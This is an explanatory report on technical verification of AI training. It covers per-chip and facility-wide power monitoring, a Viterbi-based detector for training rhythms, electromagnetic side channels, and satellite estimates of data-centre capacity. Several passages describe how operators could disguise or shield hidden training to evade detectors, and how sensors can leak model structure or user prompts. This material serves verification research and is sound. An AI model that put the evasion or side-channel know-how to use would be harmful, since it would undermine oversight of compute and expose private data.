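Both probe studies used an H200, so nobody has shown that their detectors work on other chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results across nine chip models are encouraging, but they come from telemetry rather than a probe. The language models were small by current standards, and none of the three studies included training across several machines, which is how leading developers train their models.

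Larger training runs could be easier or harder to recognise. The constant exchange of data between chips might make training easier to recognise, as it did in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. But the steps also take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6.2 seconds per step for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024. At that pace, roughly one in five five-second windows would contain no parameter update. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training trace included a complete update, and Kimpson excluded windows with only part of a step from the detection rates. A verifier could use longer windows, but would then take longer to raise an alarm.

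The tests with probes also assumed an unusually passive operator, who could not adjust the disguise in response to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp fixed their four disguises in advance, and Kimpson did not test disguise D, the one that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's detector. Rahman and Tajdari did let the operator adapt, and this produced their lowest detection rate. Kimpson's margin was thin even without disguise D or an adaptive operator. The lowest score from hidden training was 0.658, just above the alarm threshold of 0.629, while declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68.

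Declared work at a real data centre would also be more varied than one model decoding, reading prompts and idling. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to run a small number of popular models, which would keep the set of references manageable, but no one has measured how false alarms increase as the set grows. Developers are also increasingly using models to generate training data for other models, and Scher and Thiergart warn that this could come to account for most of the computation used in training. Power traces would correctly show most of this work to be inference, even though it is part of training.

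## Recognising AI training at a facility's power meter

A single meter on a building's supply is cheaper than a probe on every chip's power cable, but it records only the combined power of all the machines and the cooling. This hides the fine detail of a training step. A slower signal is still visible because chips that train together make the whole building's power rise and fall, often about once a second.

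### Why the chips move together

Each chip in a large training run works through its own share of the examples and then exchanges gradients with the others. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so thousands of chips calculate and then wait in unison. An H100's power falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it stops calculating to communicate, according to *EasyRider*. A job on 50,000 chips might therefore draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating.

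Fluctuations in chips' power draw would mostly cancel out if they happened at unrelated times. If 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts independently, their total varies by only about 30 kilowatts, but if they vary in step, it varies by 3 megawatts. Chips running inference answer unrelated requests, and the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not cause similar swings across a facility.

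The length of the cycle depends on the model, the hardware and the size of the job. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that most of the fluctuation in the recorded power of a large job on H100s was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz).

### A known problem for grid engineers

*Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) describes power swings of tens of megawatts at Google's training clusters, which can repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. Generators at opposite ends of a long transmission line can swing against each other at less than 1 Hz, and the shafts of large turbines twist at natural frequencies from about 7 Hz upwards. A load that varies at one of these rates can endanger the grid by amplifying the motion through resonance. Choukse and colleagues compare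 the risk with an incident in January 2019, when power swings of about 200 megawatts from a faulty plant in Florida drove a grid oscillation until operators disconnected the plant.

Grid operators have begun to limit rapid swings in power demand. The Texas operator ERCOT proposes that a load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 megawatts within five seconds, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026). *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued its most serious level of alert about large computing loads.

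One utility has published measurements of such a cycle taken outside the building. In July 2025, engineers at Dominion Energy in Virginia noticed the power on a transmission line swinging by 10–15 megawatts at 0.4 Hz after another line had gone out of service. They first suspected an unstable grid. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, traced the swings to a 100-megawatt data centre whose load had also been cycling before the outage. Over about a year, the frequency was 0.7 Hz at first and 0.4 Hz later, but most often 0.2 Hz. In December 2024 it drifted continuously. The paper does not identify the computers' workload, which may not have been training. The swings were not visible at the nearest power station because the grid had spread them over many lines, so a verifier would need a meter on or near the site's own supply.

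### Between the chips and the meter

Electrical transformers store almost no energy, so a one-second cycle in power draw passes through them nearly unchanged. The capacitors in ordinary power supplies store only enough energy to cover milliseconds. Equipment that operators install to protect the grid smooths the cycle much more.

Google changed its compiler to keep its chips busier between bursts of calculation. This cut the power swings by nearly half and reduced performance by less than 1%. NVIDIA's GB200 can keep its power draw above a set floor, but when Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, the job used 10.5% more energy. Batteries or capacitors in the racks waste much less energy. The design in *EasyRider* would spread a sudden drop in the power drawn from the grid over tens of seconds.

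Energy storage that flattens the load completely would remove the signal from the building's meter. If the 50,000-chip job calculates for 0.7 seconds and communicates for 0.3 seconds in each one-second cycle, the storage has to absorb and release only about 1.6 kilowatt-hours each time. But it would have to charge at nearly 20 megawatts and go through 8.6 million cycles in a hundred days, so the main costs are power electronics and wear.

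Honest operators have good reasons to smooth their load, so a verifier cannot treat a flat load as suspicious. For example, Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculate that a strong once-a-second swing lowers the efficiency of a rack's power conversion from 96.8% to 96.0%. The verifier's best response is to put a meter between the chips and the energy store that smooths the load, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the racks, the meters have to go there too, and the verifier loses much of the convenience of a single meter.

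### A simulated data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector for this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they tested it on simulated power traces.

The simulated training follows a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Each run's power use rises and falls at a base rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Power stays high for 55–80% of each cycle and then falls by about 30%, and the cycle length varies randomly by about 10%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham added a slow drift in the rate, because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow a whole run for minutes or hours.

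Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so the three researchers built their own model of it. It has a steady base, random fluctuations spread over 0.1–4 Hz, and short pulses when the chips read new prompts. They deliberately gave it more fluctuation than training in the range they searched, but no single dominant frequency.

The detector had to distinguish two versions of the same data centre. In one, a large training run accounted for 90% of the computers' peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. In the other, inference replaced the large run but the smaller jobs remained, so a detector that reacted to any training would fail.

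### Following a drifting line

A trace's spectrum gives the strength of its fluctuations at each frequency, and a steady rhythm shows up as a peak at one frequency. If the rhythm drifts, the peak in a spectrum of the whole trace spreads over neighbouring frequencies. The detector therefore cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping 16-second segments and calculates a spectrum for each, at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart.

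It then divides each value by the median for its segment and takes the natural logarithm to get the contrast, *L*. A contrast of 2.5 means the fluctuation's power at that frequency is about 12 times the segment's median.

Finally, the detector looks for the best path through the grid of segments and frequencies. A path earns the contrast of every cell it visits and loses one point for each frequency step it moves between segments. Its score is

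*V* = (sum of contrasts − number of steps moved) / (number of segments).

The penalty is included because a real rhythm should drift slowly, while random peaks jump about. In the invented example below, each cell shows the contrast and, in brackets, the best total of any path ending there.

| Frequency | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 Hz | 0.1 (0.1) | 2.4 (2.9) | 0.5 (3.4) | 0.2 (5.5) |
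| 0.94 Hz | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.4 (1.9) | 2.6 (6.3) | 2.3 (8.6) |
| 0.88 Hz | 2.5 (2.5) | 2.2 (4.7) | 0.3 (5.0) | 0.1 (5.4) |
| 0.81 Hz | 0.3 (0.3) | 0.1 (1.6) | 0.2 (3.9) | 0.4 (4.7) |

The best way to reach 1.00 Hz in segment 2 is from 0.88 Hz, two steps away, for a total of 2.5 − 2 + 2.4 = 2.9. Staying at 0.88 Hz gives 2.5 + 2.2 = 4.7. The highest total in the last column is 8.6, and tracing it back gives the path 0.88, 0.88, 0.94, 0.94 Hz, with a score of 8.6/4 = 2.15. A path through the strongest cell of every segment includes the stray 2.4 at 1.00 Hz, but it moves three steps, which reduces its total to 6.8.

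This method is called Viterbi tracking, and engineers also use it to follow the sound of ships in sonar recordings. If the contrasts represent the evidence in each cell and the penalty represents how unlikely each move is, the highest-scoring path is the most probable one. The full grid has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the detector needs only about 18,500 comparisons because it keeps only the best path to each cell.

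Every trace has a best path, even if it is pure noise, so the verifier needs a threshold score. In the simulations, 1% of traces without the large run scored above about 0.91. One example of inference scored 0.73.

### How close the tracker comes to the best possible test

A low detection rate could mean that the detector is poor or that the traces do not contain enough information. To separate these explanations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham compared the tracker with an optimum that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson identified in 1933. For a trace *x*, calculate

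Λ = *p*(*x* if training is running) / *p*(*x* if only declared work is running),

where *p* is the probability of recording that trace. Neyman and Pearson proved that no test with the same false-alarm rate can detect more than one that raises an alarm whenever Λ exceeds a threshold.

The simulator can produce traces but cannot give their probabilities, so the researchers approximated Λ from average spectra. They used one spectrum for the declared work and 61 for AI training, one for each possible basic rate. Each of the 61 was averaged over 2,000 simulated traces. A real verifier could not run this test, because it would need to know exactly how both kinds of facility behave.

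The approximate optimum detected every training run. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker detected all runs when the frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs without drift but only 23% at 0.4 Hz. A better detection method could therefore improve on the tracker by at most four percentage points against an operator who isn't hiding the training. But the optimum was derived for the simulated data centre, so the comparison doesn't show how well the simulation matches a real one.

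### The meter it needs

Detection stayed near 100% when the meter took only two readings a second, but fell to 33% at one. The meter also has to average each reading over half a second or less. When it averaged over a full second, the highs and lows of a one-second cycle cancelled out, and detection fell to 32%.

Two readings a second are enough only if the meter does not filter out fast changes before sampling. Without that filtering, a cycle faster than half the sampling rate appears at a false, lower frequency (aliasing), and the tracker can follow it there. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

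Grid operators already own suitable instruments, called phasor measurement units. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, these typically report 30 to 120 times a second and work well for signals between 0.1 and 2 Hz. The older control systems that most grids use update only every one to five seconds, which is too slow.

In the simulations, detection fell by at most two percentage points when the supply path smoothed out half the power swing around one frequency. Removing 90% or more of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz lowered the detection rate to 45–63%.

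### What it costs to hide

The researchers then assumed an operator who knows the detector and its threshold, and tried eight kinds of disguise across 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the 46 settings. Fixed-frequency tests were much easier to defeat, and one disguise hid 88% of windows from them without slowing the chips.

A stronger version of that disguise also defeated the tracker. It too keeps the chips running at full speed, but the model learns less from each calculation. To measure how much less, the researchers trained a 30-million-parameter language model on a single A100, with and without each of two forms of the disguise, and compared how much text it needed to reach the same accuracy.

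| | Form 1 | Form 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 55% | 73% |
| Extra computing needed | 267% | 93% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |

An operator would choose Form 2, which hides more and needs less extra computing. It still adds 93%, so a run that needed a hundred days would take 193 days on the same chips, or need nearly twice as many chips to finish in the same time. Adjusting the training settings reduced the extra computing only to 81%.

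The rates for whole runs come from combining the windows. For each window, the verifier calculates *p*, roughly the share of innocent windows that score at least as high, and converts it into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1% has a factor of at least 5, and one in the middle has a factor of about 0.7. The verifier multiplies the factors together as the windows arrive and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1,000. Five windows in a row from the top 1% would be enough. For an innocent site with independent windows, the factors average one, and the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. With 500 declared sites, the chance of any false alarm would be at most 50%.

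Watching for longer still misses some runs, however. Of the 200 simulated runs with Form 2, 26 were still undetected after a day, and for 25 runs the product did not grow on average, so this test would never catch them. Most of the hard cases had rates between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz. A statistic that adds up the evidence from all paths, not just the best one, raised detection of single windows from 28% to 36%.

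### How well the simulation fits real sites

The simulated training may understate the signal, because its power falls by 30% in each cycle, while *EasyRider* reports an 80% fall for the chips themselves. The simulated inference has less support, because nobody has checked it against measurements from a real site. If real inference has rhythms of its own, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. A verifier would need site recordings known to contain no large training run, which raises the same difficulty as the reference recordings for single chips.

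The search starts at 0.3 Hz, which may also be too high for the largest runs. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a training step for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds, which corresponds to 0.16 Hz, and the most common rhythm at Dominion's data centre was 0.2 Hz. The tracker might still find such runs, because an abrupt cycle also produces weaker peaks at multiples of its basic frequency, but the researchers did not test this. They note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer segments.

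Mixed workloads also need more testing. The tracker detected the main training run even when its share of the load fell to 20%, but smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the other 80%. A hidden run is more likely to operate alongside a much larger inference service. In a separate test, three other detectors detected every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

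The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested those three detectors on five simulated loads that involved no model training, including a repetitive program unrelated to AI, a power controller that switches on and off, and inference requests that arrive in regular waves. For every load, each detector labelled at least 97% of the traces as training. More frequent readings would not fix this in general, because two loads that draw identical power produce the same readings on any meter.

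Such oscillating loads exist outside simulations. An A100's power management made its power draw oscillate at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever its work varied. In October 2024, ERCOT recorded a 50-megawatt oscillation of about 23 Hz at a cryptocurrency mine. The grid's phasor measurements showed it as 25 megawatts at 7.5 Hz because of aliasing, which can make a fast cycle look slower than it is.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies that their own instruments produce and ignore signals at those frequencies. A verifier could make a similar list for each site, but an operator who knew the list could hide training by running it at a listed frequency. As with Kimpson's detector for single chips, an alarm is only a reason to ask questions or to put a probe on some of the chips.

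A site may also have permission to run some training. The tracker can detect a rhythm at such a site, but it cannot show whether the rhythm comes from a permitted job or how much computing that job has done. The energy reading gives only a loose limit on the amount of computing, as the bound for the A100 showed.

### Training without a common rhythm

The signal depends on many chips waiting for one another. During training on a single A100, the chip's power varied by only a few watts out of 370.

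Large runs could also lose the regular cycle in their power use. In asynchronous training, chips update the model without waiting for each other. Choukse and colleagues note that this has tended to make models less accurate, but they urge developers to explore less synchronised methods to protect the grid. In one simulation of a loosely synchronised run, the three detectors caught 47%, 59% and 100% of traces. Those traces still contained a cycle, and the tracker would have none to follow if the chips shared no timing at all.

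## Electromagnetic and acoustic signs at close range

A power meter has to go into the operator's supply line, but other sensors can pick up a computer's activity from outside its case, or even from the next room. They detect emanations, which are unintended magnetic fields, radio waves and sounds that vary with what the equipment is doing. Security researchers have long studied emanations as a way to steal secrets. A verifier could use the same signals, but only at close range.

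### Where the signals come from

Every electric current produces a magnetic field that changes with the current. A graphics chip mining cryptocurrency can draw 30 amperes. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the field close to such a chip at around 100 microtesla, roughly twice the strength of the Earth's.

Faster circuits act as weak radio transmitters. Memory clocks and voltage regulators switch at steady rates, up to billions of times a second, and the wiring radiates a little of their energy. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signal's strength rises and falls as the chip reads and writes its memory, much as an AM broadcast's strength varies with the speech it carries. A receiver therefore picks up a rough record of the memory traffic.

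Most of the sound comes from fans. Coils and capacitors in the voltage regulators also vibrate as the current through them changes, which makes a faint whine. The whine changes almost instantly with the calculation, while fans take seconds to respond because their speed depends on temperature.

### How quickly they fade

The magnetic field of a single long wire is

*B* = *μ*₀*I* / 2*πd*,

where *I* is the current, *d* is the distance and *μ*₀ is a constant, so doubling the distance halves the field. But a real circuit also has a return wire that carries the same current the other way, and the two fields nearly cancel. Well away from the circuit, what remains falls with the cube of the distance. Radio waves and sound spread over larger and larger spheres, so their power per square metre falls with the square.

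| Signal | Falls with distance as | Strength at 100 metres compared with 10 centimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field of a small circuit | 1/*d*³ | One billionth |
| Radio power per square metre | 1/*d*² | One millionth |
| Sound power per square metre | 1/*d*² | One millionth |

Suppose a server's magnetic field fluctuates by one microtesla at 10 centimetres, which a cheap sensor can easily measure. At 100 metres the fluctuation is one femtotesla (10⁻¹⁵ tesla). The best laboratory instruments can barely detect that inside a shielded room, and the mains wiring in an ordinary building produces fields tens of millions of times stronger.

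Fan noise of 60 decibels at 10 centimetres, about the level of conversation, would fall to 0 decibels, the threshold of human hearing, at 100 metres in open air. Ten thousand such fans would raise that to 40 decibels. Neighbours might hear the fans, but the noise would sound like that of any other large ventilation system.

Radio is the most promising signal at a distance because a good receiver can make up some of the loss. The Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn gives a formula for this in *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005):

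signal-to-noise ratio = (*E* × *G*ₐ × *G*ₚ) / (*a*_d × *a*_w × *N* × *f*).

Here *E* is the signal's field strength at a reference distance, *G*ₐ is the gain from a directional antenna, and *G*ₚ is the gain from signal processing. *a*_d is the loss from distance, *a*_w is the loss from walls, *N* is the background noise, and *f* accounts for noise in the receiver.

If a radio signal is only just readable at 10 centimetres, moving the receiver to 100 metres weakens it by 60 decibels, and one or two walls weaken it by about 5 more. An array of six antennas, small enough to hide in a van, recovers about 16 decibels, which leaves a shortfall of 49. Averaging *n* repetitions of the same signal gains 10 log₁₀ *n* decibels, so the receiver would need about 80,000 repetitions, lined up almost perfectly. That might be feasible for a computer screen, which redraws the same picture dozens of times a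 second, but a processor's work rarely repeats so exactly.

Walls can make radio signals weaken faster with distance. In one model for offices that Kuhn cites, the signals fall by 33 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance, compared with 20 in open air.

### From cipher machines to laptops

During the Second World War, a Bell Laboratories researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked each time a military cipher machine advanced. The spikes revealed the message being enciphered, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) recounts in its declassified history, *TEMPEST*. Army officers doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 25 metres from an army cipher centre in New York. They recorded the signals for an hour and recovered about 75% of the text within a few hours.

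Bell Laboratories proposed shielding the machines, filtering their cables and masking their signals with other signals. The army rejected the shielded version because it trapped heat and was hard to maintain, and instead told commanders to guard a zone about 30 metres across. A later rule required either at least ten teleprinters running at once or a clear zone of 200 feet (about 60 metres) in every direction, a distance the NSA admits was arbitrary.

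Sound was less of a threat, since a microphone usually had to be in the same room as the machine, and even a sheet of paper between the two could spoil the recording. Acoustic tiles made it easier to eavesdrop with a microphone already in the room, because they reduced echoes.

TEMPEST became the code name for the whole problem, and governments kept their protection standards secret. The public learned of the risk in 1985 from Wim van Eck's *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*. Van Eck, who worked at a Dutch telecommunications laboratory, showed on BBC television that a modified TV set could reproduce the contents of a computer screen from some distance away. However, *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* notes that there are few published cases of anyone gaining a practical benefit from emanations.

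Later researchers extended the idea to other equipment. Kuhn read text from a laptop 10 metres away through three plasterboard walls. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer extracted decryption keys from laptops by recording the whine of their electronics with a sensitive microphone up to four metres away. This worked because they chose the messages the laptops decrypted, which made the sound depend on the key.

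### What sensors have picked up from graphics chips

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable while the card ran a neural network. The signal drops sharply when the card pauses briefly between one type of calculation and the next. Software correctly identified the calculation in progress in 96.8% of the samples. It recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the type of calculation and the amount of data but not on the data's values.

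MagTracer is closer to what a verifier needs, because it detects one unwanted kind of work, the cryptocurrency mining that criminals run on other people's computers. A mining program assigns batches of identical calculations to the chip at a regular rate. This produces a peak in the magnetic signal at around 500 to 2,600 cycles per second, depending on the chip and the currency. With the sensor outside the computer's case, MagTracer detected 98.6% of mining across 14 models of graphics chip, with a false-alarm rate below 0.7% on every model. The harmless tasks used to test for false alarms included training neural networks. The sensor worked up to 28 centimetres from a plastic side panel and 24 centimetres from a metal one.

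Radio reception extends the range to several metres. Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a 5-gigahertz antenna and a receiver that fit in a backpack to record five consumer graphics cards running 260 networks that were new to their software. At one metre, the software correctly identified the type of layer being computed 97.6% of the time. Glass, wood and concrete walls lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. In tests on one of the cards, accuracy was still about 87% at five metres but fell to 42% at seven. In open air, the signal would lose only about 3 decibels over those two metres, so it must already have been close to the noise level at five metres. A preliminary test with a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres.

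*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recorded radio noise from a more powerful card, NVIDIA's RTX 4090, as it ran a small language model. Each generated token produced a separate burst. A verifier might therefore be able to count how many times a chip runs the model, but not the total number of tokens, because a chip usually answers several requests at once, and larger groups of requests lengthen each burst by an amount that depends on the software.

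None of these studies tested the chips that AI data centres mainly use. Detectors also do worse on hardware they were not trained on. When Xiao, Feng and colleagues tested their software on a different generation of card, its average accuracy fell to 70.5%. MagTracer's detection rate averaged 83% on card models it was not trained on, and was 49% on the worst of them.

### What a verifier could do with them

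An inspector who already suspects a particular room could use an antenna in the corridor to check whether it contains working computers. The antenna should pick up commercial equipment, because the legal limits on radio emissions are meant to protect broadcasts, and Kuhn notes that an eavesdropper can work with much weaker signals than those limits allow. But offices are full of electronics, so a signal alone is weak evidence of AI chips, and the inspector would need to match it with recordings of known chips. The lack of a signal is even weaker evidence that the room has none, since the operator may have shielded the room or switched the machines off for the visit.

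Emanations are better suited to checking that a machine is idle when the operator says it is. A power meter does this poorly because uncertainty about a chip's idle power can hide a lot of computation. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot reduce this uncertainty by studying a similar chip elsewhere, because the operator can change the idle state during the measurement. The verifier has to observe that state on site or restrict it. A magnetic sensor on the case could help, because calculations make the current fluctuate in ways that an idle chip's background tasks may not.

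Nobody has measured how well this would work, but MagTracer's tests suggest it would be weakest against work that is paused most of the time. The detector caught at least 81% of mining that paused for up to 77% of the time, and did worse when the pauses were longer. Each decision used only about a second of recording, so a verifier who watched for hours should do better. An operator who paused long enough to hide work would also lose more than three-quarters of the machine's output.

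An antenna might also reveal a chip's clock speed, but a verifier cannot always read the speed off the strongest signal. In *Kraken*, the card's software reported a clock of 2,865 megahertz under heavy load, but the antenna picked up almost nothing at that frequency and a clear signal at 2,565. Horvath and colleagues suggest that the clock was jumping between the two.

Microphones look less useful. Fan noise gives a rough indication of heat, since halving a fan's speed typically makes it about 15 decibels quieter. But the operator controls the fans, and liquid cooling removes most of them from the server.

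### Shielding, noise and crowded racks

Metal stops radio waves much better than slow magnetic fields. A changing field drives currents in the metal that oppose it, and the field weakens by a factor of about 2.7 over each skin depth,

*δ* = √(*ρ* / *πfμ*),

where *ρ* is the metal's electrical resistivity, *f* is the frequency and *μ* is its magnetic permeability. In aluminium, *δ* is about a thousandth of a millimetre at 5 gigahertz but 2 millimetres at 1,500 cycles per second. A thin sheet therefore blocks the radio signal almost completely, apart from what leaks through gaps and along cables, and barely affects the signal that MagTracer uses. This fits MagTracer's loss of only 4 centimetres of range behind a metal panel. Horvath and colleagues likewise expect metal shielding to solve the problem of radio leakage at a distance.

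Shielding is easier now than it was for Bell Laboratories, because a metal room can let air or coolant through while blocking radio. An operator with a secret site could therefore defeat an antenna outside the building at modest cost. Banks, laboratories and governments shield rooms for legitimate reasons, so a shielded room is not evidence of wrongdoing. Shielding does not reduce the site's heat or electricity use. At a declared site, the verifier could insist on placing the sensors inside the shielding.

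Background noise matters less when the sensor is much closer to its target than to anything else. In a small server room with more than 30 machines, MagTracer detected 97.4% of mining with no false alarms. A busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer lowered the radio method's accuracy by about nine percentage points, but at two metres it made little difference. Other work on the same chip is harder to separate from the hidden computation. MagTracer's detection rate fell below 50% when demanding graphics programs slowed the mining program by more than 79%.

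An antenna across a hall would not be able to pick out one chip's signal among thousands. If 10,000 similar chips are about equally far from the antenna, the combined signal from the other 9,999 is 40 decibels stronger than the signal from any one of them. Xiao, Feng and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the chips' signals but leave this to future work. An antenna might still detect the shared rhythm of chips that train together, but a meter on the supply line would be a simpler way to measure it.

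Monitoring individual machines therefore requires sensors on or very near them. Maia and colleagues could distinguish between graphics cards in one computer as long as the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Xiao, Li and colleagues believe that one MagTracer could cover all the chips in a server, though they did not test this. Their prototype cost about $40. At that price, one sensor for each eight-chip server would cost $500,000 for 100,000 chips, about as much as 16 H100s. The larger costs would be installing the sensors, protecting them from tampering and recording how each type of server normally behaves.

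### The operator's secrets

Most of these methods began as demonstrations of how to steal information, so operators have good reason to refuse the sensors. The magnetic and radio studies recovered the structure of neural networks, which companies often keep secret. A rival could use that structure to build a similar model or to find inputs that fool the original.

Sensors can also reveal what users type and what a model answers, at least on a small computer. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe against a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, while it ran a language model with about a billion parameters. They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. They could also reconstruct the general meaning of users' prompts. The conditions were favourable, because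 the researchers fixed the processor's speed and the target word always came second in the answer.

Stealing a large model's weights this way is much harder. Horvath and colleagues found traces of the weights in radio signals one metre from the RTX 4090, behind glass. But to narrow down a single weight, they needed two million recordings and had to assume they already knew seven others. They say exploiting the leak from that distance is not yet practical. A verifier's sensor, however, could stay in place for months and might be much closer than a metre.

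A sensor slow enough to keep most of a model's design secret may be too slow to recognise training. Maia and colleagues recovered network structures with 47,000 samples a second, not much more than the slower rate at which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier could still recognise training. Checking that a machine is idle should need far less detail. A device that reported only the average strength of the signal once a second would reveal little about the model. Both sides would still have to inspect the device before trusting it, the operator to be sure that it kept no faster recording and the verifier to be sure that nobody had altered it.

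## Finding and measuring data centres from above

A verifier who cannot get a sensor near a building can still photograph it from orbit or from an aircraft. Commercial satellite images cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and buyers do not need permission from the data centre's operator. The images show the site's power and cooling equipment. Analysts can use this to estimate how much computing the site could do, but it is much harder to tell how much it is actually doing.

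### What a data centre looks like

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that the chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of chips from overheating are hard to hide. They usually stand on the roof or beside the building and look like rectangular boxes topped with fans. Epoch AI also looks for backup generators, usually diesel, which form rows of smaller boxes along the walls, and for a substation, which in the United States looks like a grey slab covered with transformers and cables. A warehouse or factory may have one of these features but seldom has all three.

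*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says that a large building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. It recommends images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground or less. Analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres to count the fans on a chiller. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10-metre pixels, which show land clearing and new roofs.

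Some data centres don't show these signs. Most water-cooled chillers are indoors, and substations in China and the United Arab Emirates often are too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

Analysts rarely search without a lead. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. It found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had some there. Its analysts looked for a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone are enough to find even hyperscale data centres,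 the largest class, because the buildings can look ordinary. The operator of a secret site would try to keep it out of announcements and the news.

### From fans to chips

Once they have found a site, analysts can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

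IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The first formula includes an overhead because the coolers also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE compares power capacities rather than energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

Suppose an image shows 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, and the cooling overhead is 1.2. The IT power is then 120/1.2 = 100 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the facility power is 140 megawatts.

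The last step is to estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and networking. Images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner and the opening date, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. This guess can change the estimate considerably. 100 megawatts would supply about 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's 0.85 kilowatts each, but only 79,000 at the 1.27 kilowatts each of Amazon's New Carlisle site.

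### How wrong the estimate can be

A cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on conditions a photograph does not show, such as fan speed and coolant temperature. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other estimates available for comparison, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it tuned the model using some of the same reference data, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger.

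At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, the image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion. This close match confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not how much the computers produce.

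Mistaking one type of cooler for another can produce a much larger error. Epoch AI first took the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistically high for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for the same fan area.

Other records help to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. The estimates were based on evidence that included the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports of capacity. Much of that evidence came from companies and regulators, so a verifier could not count on having it for an undeclared site.

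### How much of the world's computing analysts have found

Epoch AI's public database, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

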